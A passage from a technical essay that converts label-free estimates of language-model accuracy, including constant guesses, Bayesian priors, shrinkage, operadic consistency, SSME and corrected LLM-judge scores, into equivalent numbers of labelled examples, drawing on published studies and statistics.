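| Model, on MMLU | Average accuracy | Spread across subjects | Guess: labels, from spread | Corrected for 100 questions | Guess: labels, from its MAE | Trained regression: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 26.7% | 4.4 points | 100 | 50 | 55 | 51 |
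| OPT-13B | 26.8% | 5.3 | 70 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| LLaMA-7B | 31.1% | 6.3 | 54 | 35 | 37 | 35 |
| LLaMA-13B | 45.5% | 11.7 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 42 |

The guess did well on the OPT models because their accuracy on MMLU was close to chance, which left little to predict. On a test of 100 questions, an accuracy of 26.7% has a standard error of 4.4 points. If every subject had 100 questions, a model with the same true accuracy on all of them would show about as much spread as OPT-6.7B did. Some subjects have more questions, so there may be a little real variation. With so little variation, a regression that changes its estimate from subject to subject mostly adds error. LLaMA-13B was much more accurate on some subjects than on others, and for that model the guess is worth only 15 labels.

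Accuracies varied more in the collection of 21 other multiple-choice datasets, partly because the number of answer options also varied. For OPT-6.7B, the guess had a mean absolute error of 10.66 points, which is equivalent to 12 labels under the sampling formula. The mean absolute error is a safer starting point here than the standard deviation, because Fu and colleagues print two different standard deviations for this setting. Scaling from the measured errors of labelled samples, as in the table, gives 10 labels, compared with 142 for the trained regression.

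Averaged over the four models, the guess is worth 38 labels on MMLU, 11 on the other multiple-choice datasets and 6 on the closed-book questions. The regression is worth 42, 87 and 18. Over all twelve settings, the guess averages 18 labels and the regression 49. Much of the regression's lead comes from the two OPT settings where counting the answer options would have done nearly as well.

### The average as a prior

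Statisticians have long expressed background knowledge as a number of observations. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what is known about a quantity before seeing the data, and its effective sample size is the number of observations that would carry the same information. Clinical researchers use this number to decide how many fewer patients a control group needs. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) reviews several definitions, including the sample size at which the expected variance of a sample estimate equals the variance of the prior. This is the same quantity as the label equivalent of the constant guess.

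The usual prior for right-or-wrong scores is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which counts as a + b observations, a right and b wrong. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* writes the variance of this distribution as p(1 − p)/(m + 1), where p is the mean and m = a + b is the size. Setting the variance equal to t² gives m = p(1 − p)/t² − 1, one less than the formula above gives. For OPT-6.7B the prior is roughly Beta(27, 73).

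If the developer then marks n answers and finds k right, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

which is the average of the prior mean and the measured accuracy, weighted by m and n. Suppose the 4.4 points are the spread of true accuracies, and OPT-6.7B gets 12 of 32 answers right on a new task. The sample alone gives 37.5%. The weighted average is (27 + 12)/132, or about 30%. Over many such tasks, 32 labels alone have a standard error of 7.8 points. Combined with a prior worth 100, they have a typical error of 3.8 points, the same as 132 labels.

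How much a prior is worth depends much more on how similar the earlier cases were to one another than on how much data they contain. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease, in which researchers gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only 6, because eight earlier trials had already recorded how 513 patients responded to a placebo. But the response rate in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%, so the 513 patients were worth only about 36 in the new trial. Similarly, if a model's accuracy varies widely between subjects, its average over thousands of labelled questions from other subjects is worth far fewer labelled questions in a new one.

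The figure of 36 also depends on the method. Other methods and approximations gave 25 to 91 on the same historical data. Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer a method in which adding N observations raises the effective sample size by N on average. All the main methods nearly agree for a beta prior with right-or-wrong scores, so the sum of 32 and 100 barely depends on which one is used. They disagree when the prior has heavy tails, meaning that most tasks lie near the average but a few lie very far from it. In one such example, the variance formula gives an effective sample size of 33 and the preferred method gives 67.

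### A fairer labelled-sample baseline

Shrinkage means pulling a sample's result towards a group average. The standard example comes from baseball. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes how the statistician Carl Morris recorded the batting averages of 18 players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season and tried to predict their averages for the rest of it. Shrinking each player's average towards the group average of 0.265 cut the total squared error to less than a third. The shrunken values keep about 21% of each player's distance from the group average, so the group average counted as about 165 attempts against the player's own 45. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2025) points out that even the group average alone predicted far better than the players' own records.

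In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used shrinkage to estimate a language model's accuracy on each topic within a larger test, with as few as ten sampled questions for some topics. They first used a regression to predict each accuracy from the text of the topic and the model's identity and confidence scores. They then averaged this prediction with the accuracy on the sample, giving more weight to the sample when it was large or when the regression fitted poorly. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for four small models and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data.

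On multiple-choice tests, the combined estimate had on average a 30% lower squared error than the sample alone, equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. The regression alone tended to be more accurate than samples of 15 questions or fewer. But its predictions differed between language models and hardly at all between topics for the same model, so it was close to a constant guess for each model.

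Shrinkage sometimes made the estimate worse. On the BIG-bench tasks that Fogliato and colleagues scored by exact match, the samples were large and the regression was very inaccurate. The combined estimate for these tasks had 1.6 times the squared error of the sample alone, which is equivalent to discarding more than a third of the labels.

The baseline of Fu and colleagues estimates accuracy from a sample of 32 labelled examples without such background knowledge, while the trained regression learns from dozens of other tasks. A developer with access to those tasks can combine the average accuracy on them with her own labels. If that average is worth 100 labels and a label-free estimate is worth 132, the estimate saves her only 32, assuming an unlimited supply of test questions. If the estimate is worth less than the average, as for three of the four models on MMLU, it saves her none. She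 could also shrink the accuracy measured on her labels towards the label-free estimate instead of the average, as Fogliato and colleagues do with their regression. The estimate's label equivalent is then its weight in the combination, provided its errors are unbiased and unrelated to those of her sample.

A label equivalent therefore indicates an estimator's skill only when compared with the constant guess's label equivalent. On MMLU, the estimate for OPT-6.7B is worth 51 labels, which shows no skill because the constant guess is worth 55. The estimate for LLaMA-13B shows considerable skill even though it is worth only 42 labels, because the guess is worth 15.

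Some recent studies include similar comparisons. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses a "population mean", the average score of other systems on the same benchmark, ignoring the new system's own runs. This guess is constant across systems rather than tasks, and it can reflect how hard the benchmark is. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) shrinks its small-sample baseline towards a prior taken from the training data. A guess can also use more information without reading any test questions. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), a language model predicts another model's benchmark score from a written description of the benchmark.

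### Tasks far from the average

The constant guess is the same for a task the model does well and one it cannot do at all, but a developer wants an estimate largely to tell these apart. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, a subject two standard deviations above the average has an accuracy of 69%. The guess is off by 23.5 points there and is worth about 4 labels.

Efron calls this the "Clemente problem", after Roberto Clemente, the best hitter among the 18 players. Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 attempts, an average of 0.400. Shrinkage reduced this to 0.294, and he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. His early average was 0.054 too high and the shrunken value was 0.052 too low, so shrinkage barely improved his estimate even though it greatly reduced the total error across the players. The group average alone would have been 0.081 too low.

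On an unusual task, using the average can make the estimate worse, as if the developer had fewer labels. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, let a prior count as a negative number of observations when it conflicts with the data. In their illustration, 100 observations combined with a misleading prior are worth only 70. Wang, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *Effective sample size estimation based on concordance between p-value and posterior probability*, criticise most other methods for treating every prior as beneficial.

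For LLaMA-13B, a prior of 45.5% is worth 18 labels. Combining it with a sample of 32 labels gives an estimate worth 50 labels on average across tasks. The estimate is worth 78 labels on a task with exactly average accuracy, because the prior happens to be right, but only 22 on a task with an accuracy of 69%, where the developer would have done better to use her 32 labels alone. The combination is worse than the sample alone when a task's accuracy is more than 17 or 18 points from the average, which is true of about one task in seven if accuracies follow a normal curve. These figures leave aside the limited size of the test sets.

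Heavy-tailed priors reduce this loss. Pericchi and Pérez explain that a normal prior moves every player's average the same proportion of the way towards the group's, however exceptional the player. They replace it with a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. An average near the group's then moves about as far as before, but the pull weakens as the distance between them grows. Their best versions reduced the prediction error on the baseball data by up to 7%. *Heavy tailed priors* (2011), which also uses the players' records from the previous season, estimates Clemente's average at about 0.372, against 0.352 for his full season. These methods need some direct observations, and without labels there are none to conflict with the prior.

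A label-free estimate could in principle detect an unusual task from the model's confidence. The results of Fu and colleagues only partly support this. For LLaMA-13B on MMLU, the regression had half the error of the guess. For the other three models, the regression had a higher average error than the guess, so any advantage on unusual subjects was outweighed by losses on ordinary ones. On the other multiple-choice datasets, LLaMA-13B's accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, yet the regression had an error of 11.04 points, equivalent to 12 labels, and the guess had an error of 11.40 points, equivalent to 11 labels.

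The developer's own questions may also be unlike all the known tasks. LLaMA-13B averaged 45.5% on MMLU, 50.3% on the other multiple-choice datasets and an F1 score of 29.3% on the closed-book questions, so even the constant guess depends on which tasks she averages. The spread within one collection does not include the risk that she chose the wrong collection. A few labels offer some protection. If her guess is 45.5%, a model with that accuracy will get nine or more answers right in only about one of every 200 samples of ten, so that result would be a good reason to discard the guess.

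## Converting two recent results into labelled examples

Most studies since Fu and colleagues' report only the error of their estimates. The inversion formula converts that error into a label equivalent, given the models' accuracy and the size of the test set. Two recent studies show how much the answer depends on the details.

### Agreement between a question and its parts

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, estimated a model's accuracy from whether it gives the same answer when it works through a question in two ways. One of their questions asks which harbour contains the island used to film the Australian version of Ninja Warrior. The model answers this directly, then answers it again in two steps. It first says where the show was filmed, and if it says Cockatoo Island, it is then asked which harbour Cockatoo Island is in. If both routes lead to Sydney Harbour,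 the model is consistent on this question. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures that describe how operations with several inputs and one output can be combined by using the output of one as an input to another. Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, treat a question with blanks in it as such an operation.

The check needs three calls to the model and doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but someone has to split the question into simpler ones. In this experiment, human annotators had written those. The model's answers can also agree without being correct. When asked about the rainiest place near a certain high school in Oregon, one model answered "coastal mountains" by both routes, while the reference answer was "the Coast Range". Ding (2026) warns more generally, in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, that a model can agree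 with itself or with other models because of a shared bias or a memorised shortcut.

Bottman and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from the agreement rate, rather than using the rate itself as the estimate. They ran twelve models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on four datasets of two-step questions. For each dataset, they fitted the line on eleven models and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth, repeating this until they had left out each model once. The 48 predictions had an MAE of 3.0 points.

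At 70% accuracy, an MAE of 3.0 points is equivalent to (2/π) × 0.21/0.03², or 149 labels. But the target was accuracy on the same few hundred questions the model had answered, so the finite-population correction applies. With 500 questions, it reduces the equivalent to 115 labels.

The label equivalents also depend on the models' accuracies, which Bottman and colleagues report as numbers only for HotpotQA, where the models had to answer from memory and were right 15% to 38% of the time. For the other datasets, the table uses an assumed accuracy of 50%, which gives the highest possible label equivalent. At 70% accuracy, the corrected values would be 168 for MuSiQue, 204 for StrategyQA and 53 for DROP.

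| Dataset | Questions | MAE | Worst error | Labels, simple formula | Labels, corrected for test size | Average of the other models: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 524 | 2.8 points | 6.2 points | 104–191 | 86–140 | 17–31 |
| MuSiQue | 500 | 2.3 | 6.9 | up to 301 | up to 188 | up to 40 |
| StrategyQA | 625 | 2.1 | 5.2 | up to 361 | up to 229 | up to 48 |
| DROP | 403 | 4.7 | 13.1 | up to 72 | up to 61 | up to 21 |

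The last column gives the equivalent number of labelled examples for the constant guess, which predicts that the twelfth model will be as accurate as the other eleven are on average. Bottman and colleagues do not report the error of this guess, but it can be estimated roughly from how well the line fits. On MuSiQue, the line accounts for 88% of the variance in accuracy between models, so the squared error of the constant guess is about 1/0.12, or 8, times that of the line. Allowing for the line's extra parameter, which is also estimated from eleven models, reduces the ratio to about 7. The agreement rate therefore predicts accuracy better than the constant guess on all four datasets, though its advantage is smallest on DROP.

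Self-consistency, a better-known signal, did not do so consistently. It measures how often a model's answers agree when the same question is put to it several times, with some randomness. With ten answers per question, its MAE was 4.6 points overall. On HotpotQA its MAE was 2.4 points, slightly better than that of operadic consistency. On MuSiQue and StrategyQA its errors were 5.8 and 5.2 points, which are worth at most 43 and 54 labels, hardly more than the constant guess.

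The label equivalents also depend on how strictly the researchers compare answers. On DROP, Bottman and colleagues count "two" and "2" as the same answer when checking both agreement and correctness. With this rule, the correlation between agreement rate and accuracy was 0.86. It fell to 0.37 under DROP's usual scoring rules, which treat "two" and "2" as different answers, and a line fitted to so weak a relation would predict accuracy little better than the constant guess. On StrategyQA, the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.69 when they had a language model compare the answers. The line would then leave 52% of the variance unexplained instead of 12%, enough to cut the uncorrected label equivalent by a factor of four if the spread of accuracies stayed the same.

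### The worst of 48 errors

The largest of the 48 errors was 13.1 points, which is more than labelled samples with the same average error would usually produce. If a developer labels the same number of questions on every dataset, and accuracies are near 50%, she needs about 125 labels per dataset for an MAE of 3.0 points. Her errors then have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The largest of 48 such errors would typically be about 9 points, and it would reach 13.1 points only about once in 40 repetitions of all 48 samples.

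Matching the typical worst error instead of the average one would take about 75 labels per dataset. That number is rough because it depends on a single bad prediction, but it is well below 125.

Most of the difference comes from DROP, where the line was least accurate. If she had bought 61 labels for each model on DROP, enough to match the MAE there, the worst of her twelve errors would have reached 13.1 points about one time in four. The worst errors on the other three datasets were also about as large as those from random samples with the same MAE. The long tail appears when one average combines datasets where the method works well with one where it does not.

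A developer with a new dataset can calculate the likely error of a labelled sample before she buys it, from n and a guess at p, but she can learn the error of the line only by testing it on models whose accuracy she already knows.

### Labels spent before the estimate

Those known accuracies came from labels. Bottman and colleagues correctly describe their estimate as label-free for the twelfth model, but they fitted the line to the accuracy of the other eleven on the same questions. All four datasets have reference answers, so the answer key used to score the eleven models would also have given the twelfth model's accuracy without error. The experiment shows that the signal works, but it does not save any labels when the questions already have reference answers.

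A label-free estimate could save labels if a person had to mark every answer from every model. Marking eleven models on the 500 MuSiQue questions takes 5,500 marks, and the estimate then saves at most 188 marks on each later model. The developer would break even after about 30 new models on MuSiQue and more than 70 on DROP. She could fit the line on fewer marks, but it would be less accurate.

She could instead fit the line on an old set of questions and use it on a new one. The reported errors do not cover this case, because all twelve models in the experiment answered the same questions. They also do not cover models much stronger than those used to fit the line. The twelve included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the largest commercial systems, and estimating the accuracy of a model that outperforms all the others requires extending the line beyond its data.

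### Learning from several classifiers at once

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, designed semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME) for a developer who has several classifiers for the same task. It aims to learn more from a few labelled examples by combining them with many unlabelled ones. A classifier here is any model that gives each possible class a probability, such as a 90% chance that a comment is toxic.

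Seven toxicity classifiers give each comment seven scores, which make it a point in seven-dimensional space. Toxic comments should form one cloud of points and harmless comments another, with some overlap. SSME estimates the shape of both clouds. It first guesses the class of each unlabelled comment from its average score. It then fits a smooth density to the points in each class, uses the densities to revise the guesses, and repeats these two steps many times. The labelled comments keep their true class throughout, which helps match each cloud to the right label.

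Write w for a class's share of all examples and f(s) for the density of its cloud at the scores s. The probability that an example with those scores belongs to class k is then

P(k | s) = wₖ fₖ(s) / Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(s)

If the probability of "toxic" is 75%, a classifier that called the comment toxic scores 0.75 of a correct answer on average. The accuracy estimate is the mean of these scores over all comments. Shanmugam and colleagues draw 500 random sets of labels from these probabilities and average the results, which has the same effect.

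The researchers tested SSME on five two-class tasks. Three used emergency-department records to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, would die or need intensive care, or would return within three days. The other two were detecting toxic comments and predicting whether a molecule stops the SARS virus from maturing. Each task had seven to nine classifiers. In each of 50 random splits of the data, SSME received 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and the researchers compared its estimates with the classifiers' results on at least 14,000 other labelled examples. The target was therefore accuracy on the task rather than on the file, so it needs no finite-population correction.

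### From 5.1 times the accuracy to a number of labels

With 20 labels, SSME's error was 5.1 times lower than the error from using the labels alone. If error falls as 1/√n, matching SSME with labels alone would take 5.1², or about 26, times as many labels. SSME's estimate would then be worth about 520 labels (26 × 20), including the 20 it uses.

The 5.1 is an average of 20 ratios, one for each combination of five tasks and four performance measures, only one of which is accuracy. The ratios range from 1.1 to 11.5, and a plain average gives the largest ones the most influence. If we instead average SSME's error as a fraction of the labelled sample's error over the same 20 results, we get 0.315, a 3.2-fold reduction in error. Squaring 3.2 gives 10 times as many labels, compared with 26 times from squaring 5.1.

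For accuracy alone, the published errors can be converted into labelled examples in two ways. The first is to square the ratio for each task and multiply the result by 20. The second is to put SSME's MAE and the true accuracy, averaged over the classifiers, into the inversion formula.

| Task | Average accuracy | MAE of 20 labels | MAE of SSME | Ratio | Labels, from squared ratio | Labels, from inversion formula |
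|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within three days | 97.7% | 5.11 points | 0.45 points | 11.4 | 2,580 | 710 |
| Death or intensive care | 93.8% | 5.19 | 0.67 | 7.7 | 1,200 | 820 |
| Hospital admission | 74.0% | 7.32 | 1.88 | 3.9 | 303 | 347 |
| Virus inhibition | 92.6% | 6.11 | 2.30 | 2.7 | 141 | 82 |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 5.95 | 2.34 | 2.5 | 129 | 104 |

The two conversions roughly agree for hospital admission but differ more than threefold for return visits. A value of 2,580 labels is hard to believe because SSME had only 1,020 examples. Labelling all of them would have given an MAE of about 0.37 points, not far below SSME's 0.45.

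The baseline is at fault, because Shanmugam and colleagues made sure that every labelled sample contained at least one example of each class, so it was not a simple random sample. Only about 3% of patients return within three days, and 20 randomly chosen patients would include none of them more than half the time. All nine classifiers are 97.7% accurate, evidently because they hardly ever predict a return. They will therefore usually get at least one patient wrong in a sample of 20 that must include a returning patient, which puts their accuracy on that sample at 95% or less. The baseline's MAE with 20 labels was 5.1 points, while the sampling formula gives 2.7 for 20 random labels.

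This also breaks the square-root rule, under which going from 20 to 100 labels should divide the error by √5, or about 2.2. The error fell by a factor of 2.0 for hospital admission, where the classes are nearly balanced, but by a factor of 3.6 for return visits, because the requirement distorts a sample of 100 much less than a sample of 20.

The inversion formula avoids the problem because it assumes random labels. Its five results average about 410 labels, and their harmonic mean is about 180. The harmonic mean suits a developer who buys the same number of labels for every task.

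Shanmugam and colleagues measured a label equivalent directly for only the expected calibration error, the typical gap between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. They drew labelled samples of 10 to 1,000 examples and found the sample size whose estimation error came closest to SSME's. The average was 539 labels, against 110 for the next best method. The closeness of 539 to 520 is a coincidence, because the average ratio for calibration error alone was 7.2, and squaring that gives a prediction of more than 1,000 labels, nearly twice what they measured.

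### What more labels add

With 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's error in estimating accuracy on each task is almost the same regardless of the number of labels, so the factor of 26 does not mean that 100 labels become worth 2,600. Averaged over the five tasks, SSME's error was 1.5 points with both 20 and 100 labels, while the error from using the labels alone fell from 5.9 points to 2.3. On virus inhibition, 100 labels alone gave a smaller error than the same 100 labels with SSME (2.0 points against 2.4).

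Part of that error is bias. For three of the toxicity classifiers, which share a training method, SSME's estimates were on average 3.4 points too high. They varied by only about one point between splits, so the error was similar nearly every time. A labelled sample with the same MAE would sometimes be almost exactly right and sometimes off by ten points. Here the label-free part of the estimate makes the worst errors smaller than those of an equivalent sample, whereas with operadic consistency it made them larger. But the bias differs between classifiers, so it can still put them in the wrong order.

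SSME also did well on average, but unevenly, on two tasks with classifiers built from language models. For sorting news articles into four topics, the inversion formula gives 46 labels, only 26 more than SSME used. With 100 labels, SSME did worse on this task than the labels alone. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the formula gives about 280 labels. Shanmugam and colleagues summarise these results as an improvement of 2.3 times. That figure matches the average of the error fractions, so the comparable figure for the first five tasks is 3.2 rather than 5.1.

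### When the clouds do not match the classes

SSME depends on the clouds corresponding to the true classes, and 20 labels can do little to ensure that they do. If all the classifiers mistake sarcasm for abuse, sarcastic comments will fall in the toxic cloud and SSME will count the shared mistakes as correct answers. Ding's warning about agreement applies here too. SSME does not assume that the classifiers make independent errors, and the average correlation between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.93 in these tasks, but a classifier that only repeats the others adds no information about the true label.

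On the toxic comments, SSME's MAE fell from 4.7 points with two classifiers to 2.2 with all seven. By the inversion formula, those errors correspond to about 26 and about 114 labels. A developer with two models would gain the equivalent of six labels.

The estimate's worth also depends on how much the clouds are smoothed. With the smoothing rule that Shanmugam and colleagues chose, the estimate for toxic comments is worth about 104 labels. Another standard rule raised the MAE to 3.8 points, which makes the estimate worth 39 labels, and one fixed setting raised it to 4.4 points, which makes it worth 29. A developer with only 20 labels cannot reliably tell which setting suits her data.

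Smooth densities are also harder to estimate when there are more classes. On an image task with nine classes, the standard version of SSME had an error of 8.8 points, compared with 6.6 for the 20 labels alone, so using it was equivalent to discarding almost half of the labels. A version that models the densities with a neural network reduced the error to 2.7 points, but it was less accurate than the standard version on all five two-class tasks.

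The labelled and unlabelled examples must also come from the same source. If the developer has labelled last year's comments and wants to know the accuracy on this year's, the scores for each class may be distributed differently. SSME also needs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, so she cannot apply it directly to a model that answers customer questions in its own words.

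## Why an uncorrected judge score has no fixed label equivalent

A developer whose model answers customer questions in its own words often uses a judge model to grade them. The raw judge score is the share of answers that the judge accepts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show the problem with this score using a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones.

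Suppose that 500 of her 1,000 answers are correct. The judge accepts about 450 of these and about 150 of the other 500, so the raw score is 60% when the true accuracy is 50%. For a true accuracy of p, the expected raw score is

r = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

and the bias is r − p = 0.3 − 0.4p. The score is too high when accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. At exactly 75% the judge wrongly rejects 75 of 1,000 answers and wrongly accepts another 75, so its mistakes cancel out.

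### The bias floor

Judge verdicts cost little, so the developer can collect as many as she has answers. With N verdicts, the mean squared error of the raw score is the squared bias plus r(1 − r)/N. The second term vanishes as N grows, which leaves a label equivalent of

n = p(1 − p) / bias²

The table gives the label equivalent for this judge, with accuracy on the task as the target.

| True accuracy | Expected raw score | Bias | Labels, 100 verdicts | Labels, 1,000 verdicts | Labels, unlimited verdicts |
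|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | +18 points | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 | 41 | 63 | 67 |
| 70% | 72% | +2 | 87 | 349 | 525 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 80% | 78% | −2 | 76 | 280 | 400 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 | 18 | 24 | 25 |

At 50% accuracy, going from 1,000 verdicts to an unlimited number makes the estimate worth only one more label. Extra verdicts help much only when accuracy is close to 75%. The developer can't know whether they will help, because the label equivalent depends on the accuracy she is trying to measure. If she checks the judge on a version of her model that is 75% accurate, the judge will seem almost perfect. When a later version reaches 90%, the same judge's estimate is worth only 25 labels, and the measured improvement is 9 points instead of 15.

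An average over tasks has the same weakness. If accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, 50 labels per task would match the judge's average squared error. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 50%, four labels per task would be enough. The label equivalent also depends on the error measure. A constant error of 10 points has an MAE and an RMSE of 10 points, but a labelled sample's MAE is only 0.8 times its RMSE. At 50% accuracy, matching the judge's MAE therefore takes 16 labels, while matching its RMSE takes 25.

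With a labelled sample, the developer can calculate the likely error from the sample itself. Applying the same formula to 1,000 judge verdicts with a raw score of 60% gives an interval of 57% to 63%, which excludes the true accuracy of 50%. With 10,000 verdicts, the interval narrows to 59% to 61% and still excludes it. The verdicts alone can't reveal this error, because a perfect judge would also give a raw score of 60% to a model that was 60% accurate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found that such intervals around raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of an experiment, although the "true" values were scores from a stronger language model, not from people.

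Survey researchers know this problem from samples in which people choose whether to respond. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, defines an effective sample size in the same way as the label equivalent, by matching the mean squared error of a simple random sample. It is approximately

n = f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

where f is the share of the population that responds and ρ is the correlation between responding and the answer given. Data from the 2016 US presidential election suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are worth about 400 random ones. Meng points out that researchers cannot estimate ρ from the responses themselves, and sums up the effect of larger samples as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". But Meng's formula assumes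 truthful answers, so the error disappears if everyone responds. A judge can mark every answer in the file and the bias will remain.

### Correcting the score

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, she can undo the bias. Write a for the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and b for the share of incorrect ones. (In medical statistics, a is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − b its specificity.) The expected raw score is ap + b(1 − p), and solving for p gives

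p = (r − b) / (a − b)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For Lee and colleagues' judge, a raw score of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, or 50%.

To learn a and b, someone has to mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. With m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in that sample, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

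variance = [ r(1 − r)/N + p²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/m₀ ] / (a − b)²

The first term comes from the limited number of verdicts and the other two from the uncertainty in a and b. All three are divided by (a − b)², so the corrected estimate is very noisy when the judge barely distinguishes right from wrong answers. The correction also needs a raw score that varies with the true one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects, which left nothing to correct.

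The correction removes the bias floor, since the error now shrinks as the developer marks more answers. But she could have used those marks to measure accuracy directly. Suppose she draws m answers at random from her task and has unlimited verdicts. About mp of the marked answers will be correct and m(1 − p) incorrect, and comparing the variance with p(1 − p)/m gives a label equivalent of

n = m × p(1 − p)(a − b)² / [ p·a(1 − a) + (1 − p)·b(1 − b) ]

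Lee and colleagues give n > m as the condition for the corrected score to beat human marking alone. The table applies the formula to 100 marked answers, for their judge and two others that each recognise correct and incorrect answers equally well.

| True accuracy | Judge that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of incorrect answers | Judge right 90% of the time | Judge right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
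| 50% | 60 labels | 178 labels | 426 labels |
| 70% | 60 | 149 | 358 |
| 90% | 32 | 64 | 153 |
| 95% | 18 | 34 | 81 |

Correcting the score of the judge in the first column never helps. Even in the best case, when the model's accuracy is about 60%, using 100 labels to correct the score is only as good as averaging 63 labels, so the developer would do better to average her marks and ignore the judge. A judge with equal error rates must be right more than 85.4% of the time for there to be any model accuracy at which it helps. One that is right 90% of the time helps only if the model's accuracy is between 17% and 83%. Very accurate models are hard to evaluate this way because a few labels already measure their accuracy closely, while the judge still makes mistakes just as often.

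These figures apply to the Rogan–Gladen correction, not to every way of combining marks with verdicts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the marks to correct the judge's average error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the marked and unmarked answers come from the same source.

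### The test on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. They estimated a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which users preferred its answer. They treated the users' votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to estimate the win rate.

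The raw score was biased for all six models in the study, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were wide, at about 9 to 13 points either way. The sampling formula converts these widths to label equivalents of 36 to 114, depending on the model.

The researchers also compared seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on pairs involving Alpaca-13B, one of the six models. None met the condition for beating human marking alone. But on AlpacaEval, another test based on human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. A judge's error rates depend on what it judges, so a developer can't assume a result from one benchmark holds for her own questions.

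An unbiased score does not necessarily rank models better. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never put all six models in the right order, and the corrected scores did so in 37% of the splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of the splits and the corrected scores in only 46%, because the noise from estimating the error rates outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When the researchers used 40% of the pairs to estimate those rates, the corrected scores gave the right order in 75% of the splits and the raw scores in 61%.

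### Reusing old marks

The correction is more useful if the developer can reuse marks from an earlier task. Suppose she has 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers that an expert marked last year, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on this year's questions. With 1,000 new verdicts and no new marks, the variance formula gives a label equivalent of 91 at 50% accuracy and 37 at 90%. Every later task would use the same estimated error rates, so any sampling error in them would affect all the later accuracy estimates.

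Lee and colleagues simulated this situation with the judge from their example. They fixed the accuracy of the new answers at 50%, varied that of the marked answers from 25% to 75%, and kept the judge's error rates the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased throughout. The other methods they tried did not, because they assume that the two sets have the same accuracy or that the judge has the same average error on both. If the marked answers are 75% accurate, the judge's average error on them is zero, so PPI would leave the whole 10-point bias on the new answers uncorrected.

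Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the advantage on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. When they varied how often users preferred the first answer in the marked set, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average. Their own method, which learns how the judge's numerical scores relate to the true ones, was off by 14 points when users preferred the first answer in 30% or 70% of the marked set but about 51% of the test set. When the shares matched, their method had an RMSE of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The correction loses information by reducing each score to a yes or no, and it magnifies the remaining errors by dividing by a − b, which was only about 0.4 here.

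A method that is robust to a change in accuracy can still fail if the judge's behaviour changes. If the new answers are longer or more fluent, for example, the judge may accept more of the incorrect ones. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan learned the relation between judge scores and true scores from one model's answers and applied it to other sets of answers. The relation held for a larger model and for a different prompt, but it gave a score 31 points too high, on a 100-point scale, for a model instructed to give poor, confusing answers.

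### Error rates that differ between models

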